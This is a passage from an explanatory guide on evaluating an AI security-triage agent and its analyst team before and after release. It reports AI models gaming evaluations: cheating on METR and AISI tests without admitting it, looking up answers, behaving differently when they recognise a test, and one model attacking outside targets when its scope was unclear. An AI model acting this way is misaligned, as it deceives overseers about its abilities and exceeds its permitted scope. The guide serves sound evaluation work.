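SIR-Bench, from Amazon Web Services, is closer to the alert company's work. It contains 794 cloud security cases, built by replaying patterns from real incidents. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) report in *SIR-Bench* that Amazon's agent detected 97.1% of the attacks and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. They say human analysts typically detect 85–90% of attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false alarms.

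The human figures come from operational data, not from people working on the 794 cases. Real analysts may have had harder cases, less time or missing logs, so the difference could come from those conditions rather than the agent. Nobody tested analysts and the agent together. An agent that wrongly reports 26.6% of harmless alerts would also overwhelm the alert company, producing about 263 false reports a day from 990 harmless alerts. The real number would probably be lower, because the harmless cases in SIR-Bench look suspicious.

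SIR-Bench counts the relevant facts an agent finds beyond those in the alert, a measure worth borrowing. An agent that only rephrases the alert can still guess the right verdict, but it gives the analyst no further evidence to check the verdict against.

### What hundreds of experiments found

Outside security, researchers have compared people, AI and human-AI teams often enough to look for patterns. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Because the experiments measured performance in different units, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples.

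On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Teams beat both when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when it was better than the people (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one set of experiments show the difference:

| Task | People | AI | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
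| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one is unlikely to notice which of the AI's answers are wrong. This hypothesis is plausible. If it is right, the alert company's analysts may become less able to improve on the agent's decisions as the agent gets better, even if they remain just as good at their own work.

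Later work has questioned how far the negative average applies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect among its studies from 2022–23. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most participants had no chance to find out when the AI was reliable. The typical study was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether people had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers behind the review included conditions with such feedback.

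When the AI explained its answers and people also learnt the outcomes, teams tended to beat the better partner (0.30, though the uncertainty range included zero). With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than the better partner (−0.31). None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so Berger and colleagues can't say it caused the difference. Still, the pattern is a good reason to measure the alert company's team only after the training, in which analysts learn the right answers after every shift.

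Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated their review for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers and finds a similar pattern, with an effect size of 0.53 for human-AI teams compared with people alone and −0.35 compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on less than a tenth of the data. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check.

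In the newer studies, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that fixed such a division in advance, and in most of the others a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The alert company can test directly whether dividing the work helps. In some runs, the analysts could make the final decision on every report. In others, the agent's reports would be final, and the analysts would spend their time on server decisions and on rechecking closed alerts without seeing the agent's verdicts.

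## Checking whether the scores can be trusted

Suppose the alert company's team passes. Over five test days it finds 46 of 50 attacks (92%), and the analysts catch 15 of 20 seeded errors (75%). Everyone is pleased, so nobody is in a hurry to look for mistakes in the figures. But good scores can mislead in several ways:

| What goes wrong | Effect on the score | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or the analysts already know the answers | Too high | Use unseen scenarios and read the transcripts |
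| The agent satisfies the scorer without doing the job | Too high | Add runs that nobody can solve honestly |
| The scorer makes mistakes | Too high or too low | Feed it answers that deserve a known score |
| The agent or the analysts act differently because it is a test | Usually too high, sometimes too low | Vary the signs of a test, then compare with live work |

### Answers that leaked

Developers long compared models using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from the history of open-source software. The problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in models' training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original solution or exact details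 of the problem's wording, and in one case the Google model needed only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

An agent can also look up answers during the test. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, CAISI caught GPT-5 doing this three times and OpenAI's o3 once. NIST, the US standards institute that includes CAISI, reports that the testing company Scale AI blocked a website hosting many benchmarks and saw performance fall by about 15%. A sealed range has no internet access, but the range itself may contain the answers. In the Dynamic Cyber Ranges experiments, for example, an attacking agent read the defender's instructions.

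The alert company's main risk comes from its suppliers. If the range supplier sells the same scenarios to many customers, the agent's developers may have trained the agent on them. Analysts also leak answers, for instance by mentioning over lunch that Tuesday's intruder came in through the payroll clerk's laptop.

The company can compare the supplier's scenarios with ones its testers wrote themselves. Suppose the team found 29 of 30 attacks in the supplier's scenarios but only 17 of 20 in the new ones. The agent may have remembered the supplier's scenarios, but the gap could also be luck, or the new attacks could be harder. A better check is to change a familiar scenario just enough to make the remembered answer wrong. For example, the intruder could now start on the receptionist's laptop, while the clerk's laptop really is under maintenance. If the agent isolates the clerk's laptop anyway,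 it is probably working from memory. The transcripts may also show it going to the right machine before reading any log that points to it.

### Scores without the work

Suppose the scorer counts an attack as found whenever the agent reports any alert from the machine under attack. The agent could then report one alert per machine every hour and get full marks for recall without recognising a single attack. This could happen without any intent to deceive, because developers who keep whichever version scores best on the range may select for this habit without noticing.

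In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts:

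| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting those attempts as failures may underrate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. The alert company should still count cheating as failure, because it is deciding whether to trust the agent, and it should choose this rule before the test.

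A proving ground can't rely on agents to report their own cheating. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked for cheating in hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. There were five such models, and GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The models often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. AISI therefore uses software to search the full record of each run, has people review transcripts, and treats the software's count as a minimum.

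Another check is to include runs that nobody can solve without cheating. According to NIST, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated on most of them. The alert company could remove every trace of one attack from the logs. If the agent still reports that attack in detail, it must have found the answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked. Unsolvable tasks also contributed to the Hugging Face incident, so the agent needs an acceptable way to finish, such as reporting that the logs look incomplete.

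### When the scorer is wrong

SWE-bench Verified also had faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, had at least six engineers review each one, and found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Some tests rejected correct solutions because of details that the problem never mentioned. One required a function called get_annotation. A model that failed all the faulty problems could score at most 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, so faulty tests probably accounted for much of the remaining room for improvement.

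OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review assisted by AI agents flagged 200 of the 731 problems as broken, and experienced engineers flagged 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

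If so, only about 70% of the problems are sound, and a model that passes 80% must be passing broken problems that make up at least a tenth of the whole set. Some tests are too lenient and accept incomplete solutions. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all problems, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. The earlier audit was unlikely to find many lenient tests because it looked only at problems that a model often failed. A company that investigates only its missed attacks is also unlikely to find many of them.

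Errors in the alert company's ground truth can make scores too low or too high. If an attack script crashes before it starts but the scorer still counts ten attacks, the team is marked as missing an attack that never happened. If the agent finds malicious software left over from an earlier run, the scorer may count it as a false alarm. But if the scorer accepts any report within an hour of an attack, it may credit a warning about a late backup. Faulty tools can also make an agent look incompetent. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that a review of 6,390 transcripts found refusals and tool faults.

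Before the test, the company can feed the scorer the output of three dummy agents. One does nothing and should find no attacks. Another reports every alert and should get 100% recall with 990 false reports a day. The last copies the ground truth and should score 100%, so a score of 94% would mean the scorer is wrong. After the test, an analyst who didn't take part can re-mark 20 successes and 20 failures without seeing the original marks.

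### Agents that recognise a test

Models can often tell a test from real use, and this can change what they do. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to measure the effect. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. The paper also cites a 2026 study of openly available reasoning models that found small effects at most.

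Suspecting a test can make a model more cautious or less. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that refuse a harmful request because they suspect a safety test, and models that carry one out because they think it is hypothetical. An agent that responds to alerts might ask permission for everything if it suspects a test, or it might isolate servers freely because it assumes no real payroll depends on them.

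Developers usually measure test awareness by searching a model's written reasoning for statements that it is being tested. Apollo found such statements in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

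A model that writes nothing about being tested may still have noticed. Donnelly and colleagues cite AISI's comparison of two Claude models:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned unprompted that it was being tested | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognised the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Anyone who had only the unprompted mentions would conclude that the newer model was less aware of tests.

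Examining a model's internal state doesn't yet reliably show whether it has recognised a test. Heidari and colleagues found an internal signal in each of six openly available models that partly separated test prompts from ordinary ones, but it correlated only weakly with what the models wrote about being tested (0.19 at most). Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the three families of tools they used to read the model's internal state could reliably predict the sign. Recognition may be harder to detect in real cases, because this model relied on conspicuous clues.

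Recognising a test matters to the alert company only if the agent acts on that recognition, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found the two to be separate abilities. The company can therefore measure the behaviour directly by running the same scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test, such as machines called "range-04" and staff who never phone, and one without them. If the agent leaves its scope in 1 of 200 obvious runs and 8 of 200 disguised ones, the second figure is the better guide to live work. If the rates are equal, the agent may behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but it may also have recognised both versions as tests.

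### Analysts who know it is an exercise

People also behave differently when they are being watched (the Hawthorne effect). An analyst on the range knows that an attack is coming and that her manager will see the results. On an ordinary night shift, three months after the last real attack, she has much less reason to look twice at a closed alert. The 75% catch rate for seeded errors is therefore probably higher than it would be in ordinary work, though nerves or an unfamiliar range could also lower the score.

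Long quiet periods make the test more like the job. The company could run blocks of five shifts in which the analysts handle only ordinary alerts until one attack or seeded error arrives at a time they aren't told. Suppose they catch 11 of 20 errors in these blocks, compared with 15 of 20 in the busy runs. The lower score is below the pass mark, but 20 errors are too few to establish that boredom caused the drop. At one error per block, 20 errors take 100 shifts, so the company can probably run only a few blocks on the range.

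A proving ground can get more results by planting unannounced errors in live work. While the agent is still on trial, testers put a wrong recommendation in an analyst's queue on an ordinary night. Software intercepts her answer, so the real server is unaffected even if she approves the recommendation. A message then tells her that the error was planted. Airport security software similarly adds images of fictitious weapons to the X-rays of real bags.

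The testers should remove any planted error that stays unanswered for long, and shouldn't plant any during a real incident. They should also tell the analysts beforehand that some errors will be planted. The warning will make the analysts somewhat more watchful, so the catch rate will apply to a workplace with planted errors and may fall if the company stops planting them.

### What to tell the agent and the analysts

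Testers want the agent to treat the range as real work, which tempts them to lie to it. But a false statement such as "you have no internet access" becomes dangerous if the isolation fails. The company can avoid most of this conflict by being truthful about authority and limits and silent about which events are staged:

| | State truthfully | Leave unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| To the agent | Which machines and actions are in scope, what needs approval, when to stop and whom to call | Whether a particular alert, log entry or message is staged |
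| To the analysts | That they are on the range, or that planted errors can occur in live work; what the testers record and who sees it | When an attack will come, how many there will be and which outputs are wrong |

If the agent asks whether this is a test, the testers can truthfully reply that its instructions apply either way, instead of lying that the exercise is real. The analysts need a phrase that stops the exercise if a real incident occurs. For errors planted in live work, a supervisor on duty should know the schedule, or an analyst might call the police about a nonexistent intruder.

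Not telling the agent whether the range is real also misleads it to some extent, because a realistic range encourages it to believe that everything is real. But an agent that stays within its stated limits is safe whether or not it believes this, and the company wants to know whether the agent stays within them.

Clear limits also change the result. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs of AISI's simulated supply-chain test when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they explicitly excluded it. (AISI's later figure of 29.2% probably comes from different runs.) The company should therefore use the same instructions on the range as in live work. Otherwise it may release the agent with vaguer instructions than it used in testing.

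### Comparing the range with live work

The checks so far can find faults in a score, but only a comparison with real work can show whether scores on the range predict how the agent will perform there. The company can start by giving the agent the logs from last year's attacks as they stood at the time, without the later reports, and comparing its decisions with what the analysts eventually established. Replaying past incidents takes little effort, but, like a fixed benchmark, the record doesn't change in response to the agent's actions, and it includes only attacks that somebody found.

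OpenAI has done the most thorough published work of this kind, though with models alone. Before release, it uses the new model to replay past conversations and forecasts how often the model will misbehave, then checks the forecast against live use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that OpenAI tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for GPT-5.4, the replay correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. These percentages cover only kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

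Newer models sometimes realise they are being tested, although The Decoder writes that the model doesn't. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which was done by a mix of models. The replay also had to simulate the tools' responses. When an AI judge compared replayed runs with the originals, it picked Astra's replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart.

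Shadow mode is the best check on false alarms, because it gives the agent plenty of real but harmless alerts. It should reveal failures like that of the Thales classifier, which failed when only the ordinary traffic changed, within days. It reveals much less about recall, since there may be no attack for weeks, and almost nothing about supervision, because the analysts aren't relying on the agent's decisions.

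The company can then see whether the range put several versions of the agent in the same order as live work did. The results might look like this:

| Version | False reports per 1,000 alerts, range | False reports per 1,000 alerts, shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 26 |
| B | 14 | 22 |
| C | 21 | 48 |
| D | 25 | 90 |
| E | 40 | 71 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. With n versions and d as the difference between a version's two ranks,

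ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8

Agreement at least this close would happen by luck about 7% of the time, so five versions are barely enough. Even if the agreement is real, it only helps the company choose between versions. The analysts would get 26 false reports from version A instead of the 10 expected from the range, so a pass mark based on range scores would be far too easy to meet.

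Teams' scores on the range also need to be compared with their live work. If the pairs of analysts who catch the most seeded errors on the range also catch the most errors in live work, the range measures something useful about supervision. If the two rankings are unrelated, the company can still use the range for practice but shouldn't use it to decide who supervises the agent.

Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for human-agent teams. The human-AI experiments described earlier measured teams in trials, contests or exercises, but did not follow the same teams into live work to see whether the ranking held. US Army Cyber Command may be able to make one, because its agents move from a sandbox to live networks under daily human review, but it has published no scores from either setting.

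## Deciding on release and testing again afterwards

The alert company's team passed its test. Over five days it met the marks for recall and seeded errors, and the agent never isolated a server without approval. The manager who bought the agent would like to switch it on, but five days of scores are limited evidence, even if the scores are accurate.

### What a clean record supports

If an agent breaks a rule in a share p of runs, its chance of getting through n independent runs without breaking it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

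p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n once n is above a few dozen

| Clean runs | Failure rate they support |
|---|---|
| 5 | Below about 45% |
| 59 | Below 5% |
| 299 | Below 1% |
| 2,995 | Below 0.1% |

After five clean days, the company can't rule out that the agent isolates a server without approval on four days in ten. To pass, the agent must do this on fewer than 1% of days, and showing that takes 299 clean runs of a full day each. The analysts don't have to take part, because this test measures only the agent's behavior, and software can approve, deny or ignore its requests. With ten copies of the network running side by side, the test would take a month.

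A good agent can fail this test by bad luck. One that breaks the rule in 0.1% of runs has a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 299 runs. The company could instead plan 473 runs and allow one failure. This supports the same claim of a failure rate below 1%, and that agent would fail only 8% of the time. The company has to choose between the two plans before the first run. If the supplier may make a small change after each failed test and start again, bad agents get extra chances to pass. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% passes the 299-run test one time in twenty. If it gets ten attempts and the changes fix nothing, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

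### Why repeats count for less

Writing 299 different scenarios is expensive, so the company might write 10 and run each 30 times. That makes 300 runs, but they are far from independent. Suppose the agent would misuse an administrator's password only if an investigation led it to the script that contains one. If none of the ten scenarios leads there, repeating them won't reveal the misuse.

Statisticians correct for this with the correlation ρ between runs of the same scenario. With m repeats of each scenario,

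effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 300 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 44

With an assumed correlation of 0.2, the 300 clean runs across ten scenarios are worth about 44 independent runs, which is only enough to support a failure rate below 6.6%. Repeating the same scenarios more often would hardly help, because ten scenarios can never be worth more than 10 / 0.2 = 50 independent runs. If the company instead had 300 clean runs spread over 100 scenarios, they would be worth about 214 independent runs, and the bound would fall to 1.4%.

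The weak point is the assumed correlation of 0.2. Runs without failures don't show whether failures cluster, so the company has to take the correlation from earlier tests in which the agent did fail, or try several values. At 0.05 the bound is 2.4%, and at 0.5 it is 14%. The formula is only approximate for rare failures, but it is still much more accurate than treating the 300 runs as independent.

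How useful it is to repeat a question depends on the task. NIST's *New Report* statistically analyzes the results of 22 language models, which averaged about 83% on two sets of questions, about simple tables and logical fallacies. Some table questions were much harder than others, but each tended to get the same result every time, so adding new questions is more useful there than on the fallacies. The fallacy questions were more alike, but answers to the same question varied more, which makes repeats more useful. NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on all questions of that kind, and two models can differ clearly on the fixed set without differing clearly in general. The alert company cares about the general figure because real intruders won't keep to its ten scenarios.

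### What the company's results establish

The 20 seeded errors from the five test days are too few, so the company gives 10 errors to each of its 12 analysts. They catch 84 of the 120, which is exactly the 70% pass mark.

If the 120 answers were independent, the 95% interval would be about 62–78%. But an analyst who never opens the maintenance calendar will miss every error that the calendar would have exposed. With an assumed correlation of 0.1 within analysts, the 120 answers are worth 120 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 63 independent ones, and the interval is

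0.70 ± 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 63), or about 59% to 81%

The wider interval is the right one if the company wants to know how analysts like these will do, including people it hires next year. If it cares only about these 12, the narrower interval is closer to right. Neither interval shows that the analysts meet the 70% pass mark. To show that by the same formula, they would have had to catch about 96 of the 120.

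After the longer tests, the results look like this:

| Measure | Result | What it supports | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team recall | 46 of 50 attacks (92%) | 81–97%, if attacks are independent | At least 90% |
| Unauthorised server isolation | 0 of 300 runs, using 10 scenarios | Below 6.6% | Below 1% |
| Seeded errors caught | 84 of 120 (70%) | 59–81% | At least 70% |

All the test results meet their thresholds, but they are too uncertain to establish that true performance does. The company should have decided in advance whether meeting the thresholds in testing was enough or whether it required this stronger evidence. According to ExecutiveGov, a draft NIST guide recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark tested, but a company still has to decide how much doubt to accept.

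How much doubt the company can accept depends on the harm. It can reasonably accept some doubt about team recall, because even 81% would be better than the 70% of attacks that the analysts used to find alone. It shouldn't do so for server isolation, because an error rate of 6% would mean about 22 wrongful shutdowns a year.

### Four possible decisions

| Decision | When it makes sense | For the alert company |
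|---|---|---|
| Release | The evidence establishes every mark that protects against serious harm | The agent gets the job as written |
| Release with less authority | The doubt concerns an action the company can take away | The agent can't isolate servers, even with approval, and only recommends it |
| Retrain | The failures have a cause that someone can fix | Analysts who missed calendar errors practise using the calendar, and everyone faces new errors |
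| Reject | The agent fails at its main task, leaves its scope by routes the company can't close, or leaves the team no better off | The analysts go on without it |

The second decision fits these results best. An analyst can isolate a server herself in a minute, so the company loses little by withholding that power from the agent. The company still has to check that the agent can't get the power some other way, such as by using the password in the script. It should also practise with the analysts, because their catch rate is uncertain regardless of what the agent is allowed to do.

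Rejecting the agent is harder than it should be, because by this stage the company has paid for the agent, the copy and months of testing. Releasing a bad agent would not recover any of that money.

The company should judge each of the three marks separately instead of combining them into one score. Suppose it gives recall a weight of 40% and the other two 30% each. Agent X has 99% recall, its analysts catch 90% of errors, and it isolates a server without approval in 5% of runs. Agent Y has 91% recall, its analysts catch 72% of errors, and it never isolates a server without approval. X scores 95 and Y scores 88, so the company would buy X, which at one run a day would isolate a server without approval about 18 times a year. Higher recall does not make up for that. A forbidden action, such as deleting logs, should block the release until someone has explained and fixed it.

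Such a rule can penalize thorough testing, because a supplier who runs 20 tests will usually have a cleaner record than one who runs 2,000. The company can address this by setting a minimum number of runs and treating a record with fewer as incomplete.

The manager who bought the agent shouldn't sign the release alone. The head of the SOC should also sign, because her analysts have to supervise the agent, and so should the person responsible for payroll, who would bear the loss. The testers sign only to confirm that the figures are right. The document should state the exact version of the agent, its scope, the remaining doubts and the date the approval expires.

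The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* in 2026. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance advises organisations to assess the risk before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and to start only when their leadership is satisfied with the level of risk. It also advises those that resume after an incident to write down the risk they are still accepting.

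### Release in stages

A limited release lets the company gather evidence that the range can't supply. It could move through four stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for moving up | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Decide on live alerts, without effect | For four weeks, false reports stay within what a shift can check, and someone has explained every attack it missed | Nothing, as this is the lowest stage |
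| Advice only | Show its findings and recommendations to the analysts | Analysts catch enough planted errors and rarely have good reason to reject its advice | A week of too many false reports |
| Action after approval | Isolate a workstation once an analyst agrees | 59 requests in a row that a later review finds correct | Analysts approve too many planted errors |
| Limited independent action | Isolate up to five workstations an hour and close listed kinds of alert | None, as its job goes no further | Any action outside its scope, which sends it straight to shadow mode |

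The 59 correct requests are evidence that the rate of wrongful isolation is below 5%, if the requests are reasonably varied. Collecting them takes a month at two a day. This evidence is probably enough for workstations, since a mistake interrupts one employee for a few minutes.

The same method fails for closed alerts because so few alerts come from attacks. If an analyst rechecks 299 closed alerts at random and finds no mistake, that supports an error rate below 1%. But only 1% of the alerts on the range came from attacks, so an agent that closed every alert would also be wrong only 1% of the time. On a live network where one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack, such an agent would pass this check 97% of the time. Evidence about missed attacks therefore has to come from staged ones. After release, the company can continue with harmless imitations of attacks on the live network, such as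 a test account that logs in to an empty server at three in the morning.

Reducing the agent's permissions should be quicker than expanding them, and it shouldn't need a meeting. But if this happens on a Friday night and the agent can no longer close alerts, two analysts will face more than 900 extra alerts a day. The company needs people on call, or an intermediate step in which the agent keeps closing only the least dangerous kinds. Otherwise, the supervisor will be reluctant to reduce its permissions at all.

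It also helps if the agent has its own account, so the company can withdraw one of its permissions without affecting anyone else's and can tell the agent's actions from an analyst's. This is one of the ten principles NIST published in October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

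Officials disagree about whether human approval should be temporary or permanent. At a Washington conference that month, Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection argued that a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department doubted that agencies with fewer staff could keep a person involved at every step, and preferred restricted privileges, continuous monitoring and reports from the tools, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight*. Each position suits different actions at the alert company, where analysts can easily approve a few server isolations a week for as long as the agent exists but can't approve 900 closures a day.

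### An AI companion in a working SOC

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example of the advice stage. The researchers spent 14 months in the SOC of a large university, where two doctoral students worked regular shifts as analysts. They built an agent, the Companion, that looks up the evidence for an alert and drafts the report an analyst files when closing the ticket. Its tools could only read data, so a bad run wasted time but changed nothing. In the last four months, they offered it to experienced analysts, who chose when to use it.

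At first hardly anyone used the Companion. It reported its findings as text, and analysts couldn't tell a real lookup from an invented one without repeating it. After four weeks, it had contributed to three of the tickets in the study. The researchers then made it attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, which its text-only model couldn't fake. Use rose, and in the last four weeks of the study analysts used it for 47.9% of tickets. The screenshots probably explain much of the increase, but the researchers also revised the Companion's instructions along the way, and there was no control group.

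Six analysts used it on 108 tickets, though three of them account for 100. Comparing its drafts with the reports they filed gives three different rates of acceptance:

| What the analyst kept | Share of tickets |
|---|---|
| All or part of the text | 91% |
| The verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) | 67% |
| The recommendation | 69% |

A company that looked only at the 91% might conclude that the agent was ready to act alone. But on 34 tickets, analysts deleted the action it recommended. All 34 were among the 70 tickets that it hadn't called benign, so an agent acting on its own advice would have done something the analysts didn't want in nearly half of those cases. (In two of the 34, somebody had already taken the action.)

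Many disagreements arose because analysts had local knowledge that the Companion lacked. Of the 40 alerts that the Companion called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign, and 15 of these involved the same kind of network tunnel. Students at this university often set up such tunnels, but no tool available to the Companion recorded that. Better instructions might fix this problem. Testing in a copy of the workplace without such students would not have revealed it.

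Banstola and colleagues find it reassuring that analysts changed verdicts and caught mistakes, including a web address that the Companion had made up. It is less reassuring that, judging by the totals, analysts agreed all 38 times the Companion called an alert benign. Most alerts are benign, so all 38 verdicts may have been right, but nobody independently rechecked them, and analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial also relied most heavily on the agent's "harmless" verdicts. Screenshots don't solve this, because they show that a lookup took place but not that the conclusion follows from it. In the one clear error of judgement, the Companion looked up a malware sample mentioned in an alert's reference notes and reported it as if it were on the machine.

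The time savings are uncertain too. The paper estimates them at 30–50% for the three main users by comparing recorded times with the analysts' estimates of how long tickets took before. One analyst closed tickets in a median of 7.6 minutes, against an estimated 15 by hand. Another took 20.6 minutes, against estimates of 8 for a routine ticket and 20 to 30 for a complex one. The recorded times include interruptions, which makes the Companion look slower, but analysts chose which tickets to give it, which could make it look faster.

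By the end, one analyst no longer worked tickets without the Companion. This suggests that the Companion was useful, but it is also a reason to schedule shifts without it.

The alert company could copy the three-part comparison during its own advice stage. If analysts keep the evidence but often delete the recommendation, the agent should stay at that stage. The company would also have to recheck a sample of tickets independently, which Banstola and colleagues suggest as a next step.

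### When to test again

A test result applies to one version of the agent, working with certain people against certain attacks. Six kinds of change can make it out of date:

| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier replaces the language model | Everything, since any behaviour may have changed |
| Instructions | A new rule about maintenance notes | Alerts with notes, genuine and false, plus the core set described below |
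| Tools | The agent gets access to the maintenance calendar | Planted text in the calendar, and what happens when it is offline |
| Permissions | The agent may now disable accounts | Wrongful and unauthorised use of the new power |
| Staff | Four of the 12 analysts leave | The new analysts' solo shifts and seeded errors |
| Threats | Intruders start imitating the help desk | New scenarios, even though the agent is the same |

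Even a change of layout can affect how people use an agent's work. When the Companion's builders rearranged its reports without changing how it investigated, analysts kept a median of 94% of the text, compared with 70% under the original instructions. With instructions that analysts had written themselves, the median was 98%. The comparison isn't controlled, but people who copy more may also check less. Also, if each analyst in a SOC rewrites the instructions, the SOC is no longer running the agent it tested. The alert company could let analysts change the layout freely and treat changes to the procedure as a new version.

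An agent can change without the company knowing. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of a new model, but the company can also run the same 50 stored alerts through the agent every morning. If far more answers than usual differ from the previous day's, something in the agent has changed. Threats also change without notice, so the approval needs an expiry date even if nothing inside the company has changed.

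Running the full test after every small change would take so long that people would stop reporting changes. A smaller repeat test could work like this:

1. Always run a core set: every scenario that tempts the agent to take a forbidden action, and every scenario that an earlier version failed.

2. Write a few new scenarios about the change itself, because the old ones may not touch it.

3. Add a random sample of the remaining scenarios. Changes have side effects that nobody predicts, and a sample chosen by the people who made the change will tend to miss them.

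4. Run the old and new versions on the same scenarios and look at those where the result differs. If six differ and the new version is worse in all six, luck would explain it only one time in 64.

5. Go back to the full test if the core set turns up a failure or the sample turns up something nobody can explain.

A small test can show that a new version is worse, but it can't re-establish a strong claim about how rarely the agent fails. If the old version had 299 clean runs and the new one has 59, the company can claim only that the new version's failure rate is below 5%, unless it has good reason to think that the change can't affect the behaviour in question. An agent that gets a new model should therefore go back a stage and qualify again for the next one. The company should also keep the old version ready in case the new one does worse in live work.

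### Official requirements

The most detailed rules for this kind of decision are in a US Defense Department (DoD) manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DoD (2024) requires testers to hold back test data that the developers never see. This data has to represent real operations, include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs, and it should grow over time. Testers also have to evaluate the people along with the machine, including whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm.

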